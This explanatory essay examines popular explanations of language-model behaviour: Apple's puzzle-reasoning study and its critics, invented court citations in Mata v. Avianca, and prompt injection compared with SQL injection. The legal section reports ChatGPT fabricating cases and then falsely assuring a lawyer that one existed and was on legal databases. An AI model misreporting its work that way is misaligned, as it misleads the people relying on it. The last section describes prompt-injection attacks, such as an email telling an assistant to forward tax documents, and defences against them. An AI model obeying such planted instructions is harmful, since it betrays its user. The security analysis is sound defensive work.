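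Training on prediction can reward looking ahead. Suppose a training text contains a question about what to call someone who studies the stars, followed by the answer "An astronomer". The model has to assign a probability to "An" before "astronomer" appears. If it has not yet predicted the noun, it might give "A" and "An" 50% each, for a score of 0.69 on that token (lower is better). If it already predicts "astronomer", it can give "An" 95% and score 0.05. Training adjusts the weights towards the better score. The example, without the numbers, comes from a researcher who worked on Anthropic's study of its model Claude and is quoted in the LessWrong post *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*.

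None of this guarantees that a model plans. Shortcuts can also lower the score, as the comprehension tests showed. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular model can plan.

### Apple's puzzles

The experiment that people cited most often as evidence for the autocomplete view came from Apple in June 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out their steps before answering. Questions from ordinary mathematics tests may have appeared in the models' training data, so the researchers used puzzles instead. They could also make a puzzle harder one piece at a time without changing its rules.

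The best known of these puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom, and the player must move the whole stack to another peg. Only one disk may move at a time, and no disk may rest on a smaller one. To move *N* disks, the player moves the top *N* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest to the target peg, then moves the others on top of it. Each added disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so *N* disks take at least 2^N − 1 moves.

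In another puzzle, River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks. The researchers gave each model 25 attempts at each size, allowed up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and used a simulator to check every move.

On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, and at high difficulty the accuracy of both fell to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the reasoning models started to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. When the researchers put the solution procedure in the prompt, so that a model only had to carry it out, accuracy still collapsed at about the same number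 of disks.

One comparison gives the autocomplete view some support. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few of them in training. If so, familiarity mattered more than the length of the solution.

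The researchers also compared reasoning and ordinary models built on the same underlying network, such as DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. Both began as text predictors, but the reasoning versions, which had further training, did much better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Text prediction therefore can't fully explain the ordinary models' failures on those puzzles.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) reports that critics treated Apple's study as conclusive proof that the models were "mere stochastic parrots". The dispute soon spread beyond specialists, and The Guardian ran a column by Gary Marcus under the headline "When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do". Apple's researchers had been more careful, noting that their puzzles cover only a narrow slice of reasoning.

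### Output limits and impossible crossings

Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argued instead that the failures came mainly from the design of the tests. A model had to list every move, and at about ten tokens per move, a long list would not fit within the token limit. Lawsen credits Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, with most of the writing of the paper.

The arithmetic shows where that explanation works:

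| Disks | Fewest moves | Tokens for one list | Share of the 64,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

No model could have passed with 13 or more disks, however well it reasoned. Apple's researchers dropped the sizes above 12 when they revised their paper. The output limit may also have mattered at 12 disks, because the prompt told models to include a complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution, and two lists would not fit. But accuracy collapsed at seven or eight disks, and at eight the limit left room for 25 complete lists.

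The positions of the errors are also evidence against the output limit as the explanation. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 or 50 of 255, and with ten disks at around move 100 of 1,023. *BeyondBench (2025)* gives an example from a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on a seven-disk puzzle. The first 22 moves were correct, but at move 23 the model broke the rules by trying to put disk 5 on top of disk 3. It then listed 40 more moves and declared the puzzle solved at move 63, although the puzzle needs at least 127. At ten tokens per move, the first error came after about 220 tokens.

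Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit. The first version of the reply assumed that models write out the full list again at every step, which would have put the limit at six or seven disks, close to where accuracy fell. Commenters pointed out that models don't do this. Lawsen corrected the calculation but kept the conclusion, and now argues that models stop early because they misjudge how much room they have. Some outputs contain remarks such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Stopping early could explain an unfinished list, but not an illegal move in the middle of one.

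Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always got it right, in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. This intervention test is flawed because it changed the task as well as the length of the answer. Writing a well-known program is different from carrying out its steps, and the models Apple tested had failed at the steps even when given the procedure.

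Lawsen's strongest point is that Apple's researchers marked every model as failing River Crossing puzzles that have no solution. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle can't be solved for six or more pairs. The researchers have since removed the impossible puzzles, though they explain the change by saying that the puzzle became less suitable. They also note that models had mostly begun to fail at three pairs, where a solution exists, so the impossible puzzles can't account for those failures.

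Dellibarda Varela and colleagues ran a better test of the output limit. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the Tower of Hanoi in stages, asking for only a few moves at a time and starting each request from where the last one ended, so each answer was short. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, struggling with as few as four disks and often making legal moves back and forth without progress. They ran only ten trials per puzzle size, on a model Apple had not tested, but the result suggests that long answers were not the main problem.

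The same researchers found the opposite on River Crossing. When they used only solvable puzzles, Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat that held four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that held three.

The larger puzzle is easier than it sounds because a four-seat boat can carry two pairs across together and one pair can bring it back. Every actor stays with their own agent throughout, so no crossing can break the safety rule, and repeating the pattern moves 100 pairs in 197 crossings. A three-seat boat can't hold two pairs, so the solver has to split pairs up and check the rule at every crossing. The same model was given both puzzles, so "it only predicts text" can't explain the difference.

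One possible cause of the errors in the Tower of Hanoi is a small chance of a slip at each move. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, its chance of a perfect solution is 0.99 raised to the number of moves, which is 73% for five disks, 28% for seven, 8% for eight and about 1 in 29,000 for ten. This looks like a sudden collapse, although the model is no worse at any single move.

This can't be the full answer. Claude did better than 73% with five disks, and it sometimes made its first error earlier with 12 disks than with ten. The errors also didn't come mainly from random sampling. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of the eight-disk puzzles with ordinary sampling, but none when Apple's researchers set the temperature to zero. The evidence points to some difficulty in keeping track of the disks over a long sequence, but none of these experiments identifies what inside the model causes it.

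*Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), which advises social scientists, describes two errors, and each side of the dispute made one of them. *Overinterpretation* means treating a local failure, such as one caused by a bad prompt, as proof that language models in general lack an ability. Readers who took the puzzle failures as proof that models are parrots made this error. *Underinterpretation* means blaming the prompt or the settings for a deeper problem, as Lawsen did, at least on the Tower of Hanoi. Argyle and colleagues add that a single failure doesn't show that a model lacks an ability, although a single success is enough to show that it may have one.

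### A rhyme chosen in advance

Three months before Apple's paper, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) described a success of that kind. Researchers examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, as it completed a rhyming couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's second line ended in "rabbit".

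The researchers found that patterns of activity representing "rabbit" appeared before the model began the second line. They had expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. The activity might have had no influence on the line, so they changed it to see. When they suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model wrote a line ending in "habit", which also rhymes. When they inserted a pattern for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme. When they suppressed a pattern associated with the rhyming sound, the line ended in "jaguar", according to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*.

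This is a strong intervention test because the researchers changed only the suspected cause and kept the prompt and weights the same. General damage to the model would more likely have produced nonsense than a new line leading up to the planted word. Another experiment in the study tested two-step reasoning. The model answered Austin when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, but it answered Sacramento when the researchers replaced its internal pattern for Texas with the one for California. If it had simply memorised the answer to the whole question, changing the state should have made no difference.

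Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even on short prompts, and that the tools may distort some of what they show. Planning one line of verse is also much easier than keeping track of 255 moves. The experiment shows that training on text prediction doesn't prevent planning, since one good counterexample is enough to show that, but it doesn't show that language models plan well.

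Lin reports that by 2025 AlphaEvolve, a search system guided by a language model, had rediscovered the best known solutions to most of the 67 mathematical problems that researchers gave it and improved on several others. If models trained to predict text could only repeat familiar patterns, they should be no help in finding new mathematics.

### What publishers tell authors

The autocomplete explanation also appears in academic publishers' AI policies. Lin, who distinguishes a model's training from the product built around it, examined several of these policies as they stood on 1 April 2026, including those of SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science (APS). Lin approves of much of what the policies require, such as disclosing AI use and checking citations, but criticizes the publishers' reasons for these requirements.

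| Policy wording | What it confuses | A better question |
|---|---|---|
| APS: models "can generate content that is linguistically but not scientifically plausible" | How a model was trained, and what a product with search and other tools can do | Which prompts and tools produced the text, and how did the author check it against primary sources? |
| APS: some are "only trained on content published before a particular date" | What is in the weights, and what the product can look up | Does this product search current sources, and how did the author verify the main claims? |
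| SAGE: models "could inadvertently reproduce significant text chunks from existing sources" | Learned patterns, and stored copies | Is the passage copied, or does it borrow an argument or structure that needs a citation? |
| SAGE and APS: models are "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking" | Skill at a task, and having a human-like mind | Which task is at issue, and how reliably does this system do it? |

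On the first point, Lin cites GeneGPT, a 2024 system that connected a language model to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without tools scored between 0 and 0.44.

Lin is a little hard on the first policy, which states only that models *can* produce implausible science. That is true, and an author who believes it will check the text. The last policy is riskier because it bases a rule on a broad claim about what machines can never do. An author who has seen a model find a real flaw in an argument may decide that the rule is out of date too. A policy can require authors to take responsibility for their papers without making that claim.

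The policies have had little visible effect on how much authors use AI. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, studied 5,114 leading journals and 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. About 70% of the journals had an AI policy, nearly always requiring authors to disclose AI use. The estimated share of AI-assisted text rose sharply from 2023, and they found no significant difference in growth between journals with and without policies. They also searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found only 76 that disclosed using AI to help with the writing.

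It would be wrong to blame this on the autocomplete explanation. He and Bu compared journals with and without policies, so their results can't show whether the reasons behind a policy mattered. They did not know when each policy took effect, and some may have been too recent to change anything. Their method estimates AI use across groups of papers and can't tell whether AI corrected the grammar or wrote the text. Most of the policies also allow AI help with writing, so a rise in its use isn't necessarily a failure.

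The low rate of disclosure is harder to excuse. He and Bu estimate that in the first quarter of 2025, about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. One reason they suggest is that authors fear disclosure will make readers doubt the originality of their work. A policy that describes the tools as incapable of critical thought might well add to that fear, though nobody seems to have tested this. Lin's better questions would at least give editors useful information about how authors checked the text.

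### The slogan as protection against overtrust

Some would defend the slogan "it's only autocomplete" even if it is wrong as an explanation, because most people will never learn how a language model works and need a short reminder not to believe everything it writes. If the slogan makes people too cautious, they lose some time on unnecessary checks, whereas too much trust could lead someone to take the wrong dose of a medicine. Bender and colleagues warned that fluent text encourages such trust in automated systems.

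The concern is sound, but the slogan is a poor way to address it. It applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help users decide which ones to check. It can also lead people to underestimate what a model can do, including the harm it might cause as an agent with access to tools. And someone who has heard that chatbots can't reason, then watches one solve a hard problem, may conclude that the warnings were exaggerated and stop checking.

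A better warning in the original argument is that people read meaning and authority into fluent text whether or not it has them. This is a fact about readers, so it stays true however capable the models become. It also gives the person with the medicine a reason to check the dose, even when the chatbot has been right about everything else.

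## Invented court citations blamed on hallucination

In February 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had sued too late. On 1 March 2023 Mata's lawyers replied with a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented, such as *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*.

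In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel traced how invented citations ended up in a court brief. Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who did the research, needed decisions holding that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing. His firm's legal database gave him little access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he "falsely assumed was like a super search engine". He first asked it to argue the point, and its answer cited no cases. When he asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, it made them up. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading any of the decisions it cited.

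Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers reported that they couldn't find most of the cases. In April, Mata's lawyers gave the court excerpts of the "opinions", which ChatGPT had also generated, and they stood by the cases until late May. Judge Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began collecting court decisions about invented material in 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had found 2,334 by 23 November 2026. The quarterly figures fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools for the drop, and he doesn't think the total is large, all things considered. Most cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's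 Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Because the database lists court decisions, it misses filings that nobody caught.

Invented court citations are usually blamed on AI hallucination. In its strongest form, the explanation is that language models have a built-in tendency to produce fluent falsehoods that look just like their true statements. On this view, the lawyer didn't lie and the software had a known defect, so the natural remedy is to connect the model to real documents or keep AI out of court filings.

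### How a symptom became a cause

"Hallucination" is a reasonable name for a kind of output. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses it for plausible falsehoods and notes that these have little in common with human hallucinations. Official guidance for judges, which the barrister Matthew Lee quotes in *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, defines hallucinations as "incorrect or misleading results" and lists possible causes separately, including insufficient training data.

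In everyday use, though, people treat hallucination as the cause. They say the brief contained fake cases because ChatGPT hallucinated. This explanation only renames the effect, as does a doctor's claim in a Molière play that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power". An intervention test also has no separate cause to change, since the hallucination is the false statement.

The label also covers largely unrelated errors. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spells the word out and reliably gets the right answer, one. Part of the difficulty is that the model receives the word as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of single letters. Kalai and colleagues also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three wrong titles. Spelling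 out words helps with counting letters and searching a library could help with finding the title, but neither would help with both.

### Facts that appear only once

Three of the four researchers who wrote that paper work at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The four argue that pretraining would lead a model to make some false statements even if every sentence in the training text were true.

Kalai and colleagues prove that the share of false statements a model generates is at least roughly twice the share of mistakes it makes when sorting a mix of equal numbers of true and false statements. Any language model can do this sorting, because the tester can count a statement as "true" whenever the model gives it a probability above some cut-off. The result assumes that there are many more wrong answers than right ones and that the model is well calibrated, which loosely means that its probabilities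 match how often things occur in the training text.

Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that make correct and incorrect forms easy to tell apart. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so if a person's birthday isn't in the training data, a model can't infer it from other facts about them.

To estimate how many such facts a model has missed, the paper borrows an idea from Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. A long list of one-off sightings suggests that many species are still unseen. In the same way, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full result is:

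error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here *s* is the share of facts that appear once, *E* is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, *N* is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A birthday has 364 possible wrong answers. With 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the two middle terms take off about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so the guaranteed error rate is 18%. (The guarantee itself holds with a probability of at least 99%.)

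Like a birthday, a legal citation is arbitrary. ChatGPT placed the *Varghese* decision at "925 F.3d 1339", meaning volume 925 of a series of law reports, page 1339, and nothing about a passenger's dispute with an airline determines those numbers. Famous decisions appear many times in the training text, but an obscure one may appear only once. Kalai and colleagues did not study court citations, however, and their theorem explains a wrong page number better than it explains an entire invented lawsuit with named judges.

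The theorem also doesn't show that fabrication is inevitable, though many people have claimed it does. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never make anything up. Such a program would be a poor model of human writing, however, and pretraining rewards models for matching human writing closely.

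A later paper, *Innovation* (2026), identifies a limitation in the 2024 theory by Kalai and Vempala, on which the 2025 paper builds. The theory has no notion of truth beyond the source of the training documents, so if a model is trained on Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even a true one. The 2025 paper instead divides answers into valid and wrong ones, and assumes that the training text contains only valid ones. Real training text contains many errors, which Kalai and colleagues expect to raise the error rate.

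### Grading that rewards guesses

Post-training could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that the standard tests make this harder. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

Suppose two models can each correctly answer 70 out of 100 questions. For the other 30, the first model responds "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets six right. On a test that counts only correct answers, the second model scores 76 and the first scores 70, even though the second also gave 24 false answers. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined used this kind of grading. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit for an "I don't know" response.

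Their remedy is to put a confidence target, *t*, in the test's instructions. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model whose chance of being right is *c*, the expected score from answering is:

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero only when *c* is greater than *t*, so a model should answer only if its confidence exceeds the target. At a target of 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. (The paper prints the penalty as two, but its formula gives three.) A guess with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, so the model would do better to answer "I don't know".

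| Confidence target | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

With the target at 0.75, the guesser from the earlier example would score 4 points (76 − 72), while the model that answered "I don't know" would score 70.

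The arithmetic is sound, but it shows only what a model *should* do to score well. Kalai and colleagues did not train identical models under the old and new grading and compare how often they made things up, so the claim that grading sustains fabrication is plausible but unproven. Grading also can't be the full explanation. When a model fails to use a fact that it can state correctly, as in the museum example, neither a rare fact nor a lucky guess explains the error.

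### A signal for familiar names

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports an intervention test on a different part of the mechanism. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's internal activity into simpler patterns. Some of these patterns indicated whether the model recognised a name as one it could recall facts about.

The researchers then altered the patterns directly, which let them make the model refuse questions about people and things it knew, or invent details about unknown ones when it would otherwise have refused. The patterns also affected the parts of the network that normally carry facts about a name forward into the answer. Since these effects came from changing the patterns, they are good evidence that the patterns help determine whether the model refuses or invents an answer.

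Ferrando and colleagues found the patterns in a model that had only been pretrained, and the same patterns controlled refusals in the chat version. They suggest that chat training made use of an existing mechanism. Anthropic's 2025 research on the internals of its models also found circuits that make a model decline to answer when it lacks the information, according to The Critical Post, in *AI*. So models can have some internal sign that a name is unfamiliar, though it sometimes fails, and they aren't always in what Kalai and colleagues call "test-taking" mode.

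A model that recognises a name but can't recall the details can easily fill them in wrongly. One of the citations in *Mata* might be an example of this failure, although nobody has examined what happened inside ChatGPT. *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* is a real Supreme Court decision from 1996, in volume 516 of the court's reports. ChatGPT produced an appeals court decision with the same name from 2008, in volume 516 of a different series, and attached it to an argument about bankruptcy that does not appear in the real case.

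### Searching real documents

If the trouble is a rare fact, retrieval ought to help, because the model can read the fact instead of recalling it. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which it did. A small industrial test points the same way. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, added structured data about the relevant equipment to a model's prompt, and a judge preferred the result to the model's ordinary answer in all 100 runs. The judge was the same model, though, and it wasn't checking the answers against known facts. (They didn't bother adjusting the temperature, since that can't supply a missing fact.)

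Legal publishers have built research tools that search real documents. Varun Magesh and colleagues tested leading ones in 2024 and found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The tools may have improved since then, so these figures are no guide to their current quality, but they show that searching real documents hadn't solved the problem at the time. The rates also don't distinguish answers that cited imaginary cases from those that misdescribed real ones.

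More recent evidence suggests that the errors now more often involve real cases. Hicks describes a 2026 test by Harvey, a legal AI company, of AI-written briefs, in which some of the models could search a public archive of court decisions. The cases they cited were real, but even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that another court had set aside, gave up points their client didn't need to concede, or dropped good arguments from earlier filings. Hicks gives no error rates, so this account can't show whether legal tools have improved since 2024.

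General search products have similar problems. The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don't Check Out* (2026) describes an audit of Perplexity, a search engine that answers questions with cited sources. The auditors checked 1,826 citations behind claims about technology companies, and 34.7% led to pages that wouldn't open or that contained none of the cited figures. Those are different failures from an imaginary court case, and a dead link may once have worked. But imaginary cases can still come out of a search too. A British prosecutor recently cited one to the High Court, and it apparently came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted by guestposter (2026), in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?*

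Kalai and colleagues argue that one reason retrieval falls short is that ordinary grading still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing useful. Schwartz's request may have been such a case, since Avianca's lawyers argued that he had cited no existing authority for his claim about bankruptcy. If none existed, even a perfect search would have found nothing, and the right answer to "show me more cases" was that there weren't any. Roig's trap questions, described earlier, tested the same situation, and many models invented an answer even though they had been given the documents.

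### Different failures under one name

A brief can go wrong in ways that call for different checks, and the *Mata* case contains at least three of them.

| Failure | Example from *Mata* | What catches it | What misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cited case does not exist | *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* | Looking up the name and citation in a database of court decisions | Asking the chatbot whether the case is real |
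| The case exists but does not support the claim | *In re Rimstat*, which concerns misconduct by lawyers but appears in the fake *Varghese* opinion as authority on bankruptcy | Reading the decision | Confirming that the case exists |
| A false report of work done | ChatGPT's reply that *Varghese* was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two legal databases | Repeating the search, or inspecting a record of the searches the software ran | Reading the report itself |

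*Mata*, the best-known fake-citation case, also involved misrepresented real cases. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists ten fabricated authorities, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases in it. Castel found that almost none of the real decisions in the brief supported the points the lawyers cited them for. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found that fabricated citations were the most common type of error up to December 2025, but misrepresented precedents were also frequent.

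Looking up a citation is quick. The non-profit Free Law Project, for which Hicks writes, offers a free service that can compare every citation in a brief with more than 18 million real ones. The lookup has to include both the case name and the numbers, because an invented case can have a real case's citation. UNC Law Library reports that legal databases have occasionally linked fake cases to real ones in this way. For a few days in 2023, Westlaw and Lexis carried the text of *Varghese*, because Castel had attached it to his order as a warning and their systems had loaded it along with everything else.

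Checking that a case supports a claim takes longer than checking that the case exists. In November 2026, a Delaware judge ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 over a brief that contained invented quotations from real cases (Brinsa, 2026, *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*). When told that the quotations didn't exist, the lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false account of the cases. A search for the case names would have found nothing wrong with either version. The lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees.

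The grading reform might reduce both invented cases and misreadings if it makes models more willing to express doubt. It is less clear that it would prevent false reports of work, since a log can show whether a program has run a search without any estimate of confidence. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, it replied that the case "does indeed exist". Schwartz also gave the court an unreliable account of his work. He said he had used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research, then admitted at the hearing that ChatGPT had been his research.

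Lexis now plans to tell readers which kind of error a decision discusses. Its proposed labels distinguish a fictional citation, a fictional case name attached to another case's citation, a fictional quotation from a real case, and a fictional holding attributed to a real case. These labels would be more useful to a lawyer than "hallucination" because each identifies something the lawyer can check.

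### What courts have ordered

Castel wrote that there was "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool for assistance. He sanctioned the lawyers under Rule 11, a federal rule under which anyone who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports their legal claims. He also found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith and noted that the case would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem when Avianca first raised it.

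Some newer rules address the sources even more directly. In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court began to require filers to verify that the legal authorities they name "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library. The wording covers fake cases whether they came from a chatbot, a careless assistant or a copied old brief. It is less clear about the Delaware problem, because a lawyer could read "accurately cited" as referring only to names and page numbers, and not to the more important matter of whether the decision supports the argument. Lee's version of the standard is better because it requires an authority to exist and to "say what you claim it says".

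Other institutions regulate AI use itself. Berkeley's law school bars it for most coursework, Hicks reports, and most leading academic journals ask authors to disclose it. A court could copy either approach, but the judge still wouldn't know whether a citation was real. A lawyer who used AI to correct grammar would have to make the same disclosure as one who used it to find every case. Many filings would soon include this disclosure, since 96% of the summer associates in a 2026 survey cited by Hicks used AI at work. A lawyer who copied a fake case from an opponent's brief could truthfully report having used no AI.

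Disclosure might still help a judge decide which filings to check first, or help investigators find out how an error arose. It would be more useful if it named the tool and described what the lawyer used it for, because knowing only that someone used "AI" is not very informative.

Judges have also begun to admonish lawyers for failing to notice fake citations in their opponents' filings, according to an ABA Journal report quoted in Currier (2026). In at least two cases, judges refused to award legal fees or grant relief to lawyers who had not pointed out the errors. This adds a second check on citations by lawyers with a strong interest in finding mistakes. Opposing counsel's checks also brought the fake cases in *Mata* to light.

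### Does the cause matter if lawyers check?

A defender of the ordinary rules could reply that none of this theory matters in court, because a lawyer has to check every citation, and the check works whether the error came from a rare fact, a badly graded test or a clerk's mistake. *Beyond the Mirage*, from the New York State Bar Association, takes this view of *LeTennier*, a New York case in which a lawyer paid $5,000 over fake citations. It treats the issue as less about the new technology than about the old duty to validate every fact and citation before filing.

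The defence is right about citations to nonexistent cases. An independent lookup catches them without any theory of how language models work, and will still catch them when the models change. If a rule were based on the idea that AI hallucinates, courts would have to revisit it each time a company advertised a new product as free of hallucinations. A duty to check avoids this problem and leaves responsibility with somebody the court can fine.

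Preventing invented citations depends on people checking them. An Alabama lawyer who had cited a made-up precedent promised that it wouldn't happen again, then cited more nonexistent cases "at the end of the very next sentence", according to a judge quoted in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. As models improve, people will be tempted to check only a few citations. Freeman and colleagues give a formula for the risk. If each of ten items has a 90% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Real errors tend to cluster, so the figure will vary, but finding a few correct citations is weak evidence that the rest are correct.

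A wrong explanation can also lead someone to misread the result of a check. Schwartz testified that he had looked for the full *Varghese* decision and couldn't find it. When Avianca's lawyers couldn't find the cases either, he recalled thinking, "ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere." He thought it might be unpublished or hard to get. Castel did not believe everything Schwartz said about his state of mind, and concluded that Schwartz had avoided confirming what he had good reason to suspect. But the mistake is common. Lin cites research showing that users confuse generating text with searching for it, and many people in the American poll described earlier thought that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database. Someone who believes that would take a missing case as a sign of a gap in the other databases. A lawyer who knows that a model can generate a citation without looking anything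 up would take the failed search as a reason to delete the case.

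## Prompt injection treated as SQL injection

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to summarise their unread email, and one message tells the assistant to forward the user's tax documents to a stranger. If the assistant obeys, the cause is *prompt injection*, which is text that a model reads and treats as an instruction even though it did not come from the model's user or operator.

Security specialists often explain prompt injection by comparing it to SQL injection, an older attack on databases. They argue that in both cases a computer receives commands and data in one stream and treats some of the data as a command. Programmers learned to prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data separate, so these specialists conclude that the same remedy should work for language models.

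### How programmers stopped SQL injection

Many websites store records in a database and retrieve them with commands in a language called SQL. When a visitor types a username, a carelessly written site pastes it into a command and sends the result to the database as one piece of text. The database uses punctuation to determine where the name ends. A visitor who types the right punctuation can end the name early and add a command, such as one that deletes every user's record.

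A *parameterised query* prevents this by sending the command and the name separately. The program first sends a command with a gap in it:

`SELECT email FROM users WHERE username = ?`

In a parameterized query, the application first sends the database a command with a gap where a user's name belongs, then sends the name separately. Because the structure of the command is already fixed, the database treats whatever fills the gap as a name. If a visitor types a command, the database looks for a user with that text as their name and finds no match.

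### Where the comparison came from

The security firm Preamble privately reported prompt injection to OpenAI in May 2022, according to its paper *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*. That September, Riley Goodside publicly showed that OpenAI's GPT-3 would abandon a translation task if the text contained a different instruction.

Software developer Simon Willison named the problem the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). He saw an "obvious parallel" with SQL injection, because programmers were building products by joining their own instructions and a user's text into one string. He hoped for a version of GPT-3 with one input for instructions and another for data, though he had no idea whether anyone could build it.

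A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already had separate inputs for instructions and data, and that attacks through the data input still worked. This was a rough test of whether combining the two in a single string was the whole cause. If it had been, separating them should have stopped the attacks.

Within days Hackaday (2022), a technology site, repeated the comparison, but Willison already doubted it. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022), he wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but not prompt injection. He quoted another programmer's explanation that fixes for SQL injection correct syntax errors, whereas prompts have no formal syntax to correct. By April 2023 he thought an equivalent of parameterised queries might be impossible with the existing design of language models.

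### Why a model has no such boundary

Developers can put a marker between instructions and data, but the model receives both as one sequence of tokens. Unlike a database, which has fixed rules for deciding what counts as a command, a language model has only the tendencies it acquired in training, and these may lead it to follow an instruction wherever it appears.

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) tried to build the missing boundary. They compared prompt injection to an old trick in which callers got free payphone calls by playing a tone that the telephone network used as a control signal. Telephone companies fixed this by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Chen and colleagues proposed "structured queries" to separate instructions from data in language models in the same way.

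Chen and colleagues' system put instructions and data in separate parts of the input and removed any imitation separators from the data. They also trained the model to ignore instructions in the data part. Hand-written attacks then succeeded less than 2% of the time. But against one model, a program that searched for effective attacks still succeeded 58% of the time, down from 97%. A correctly used parameterised query would block SQL injection no matter how long such a program searched. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that their system was not yet fully secure.

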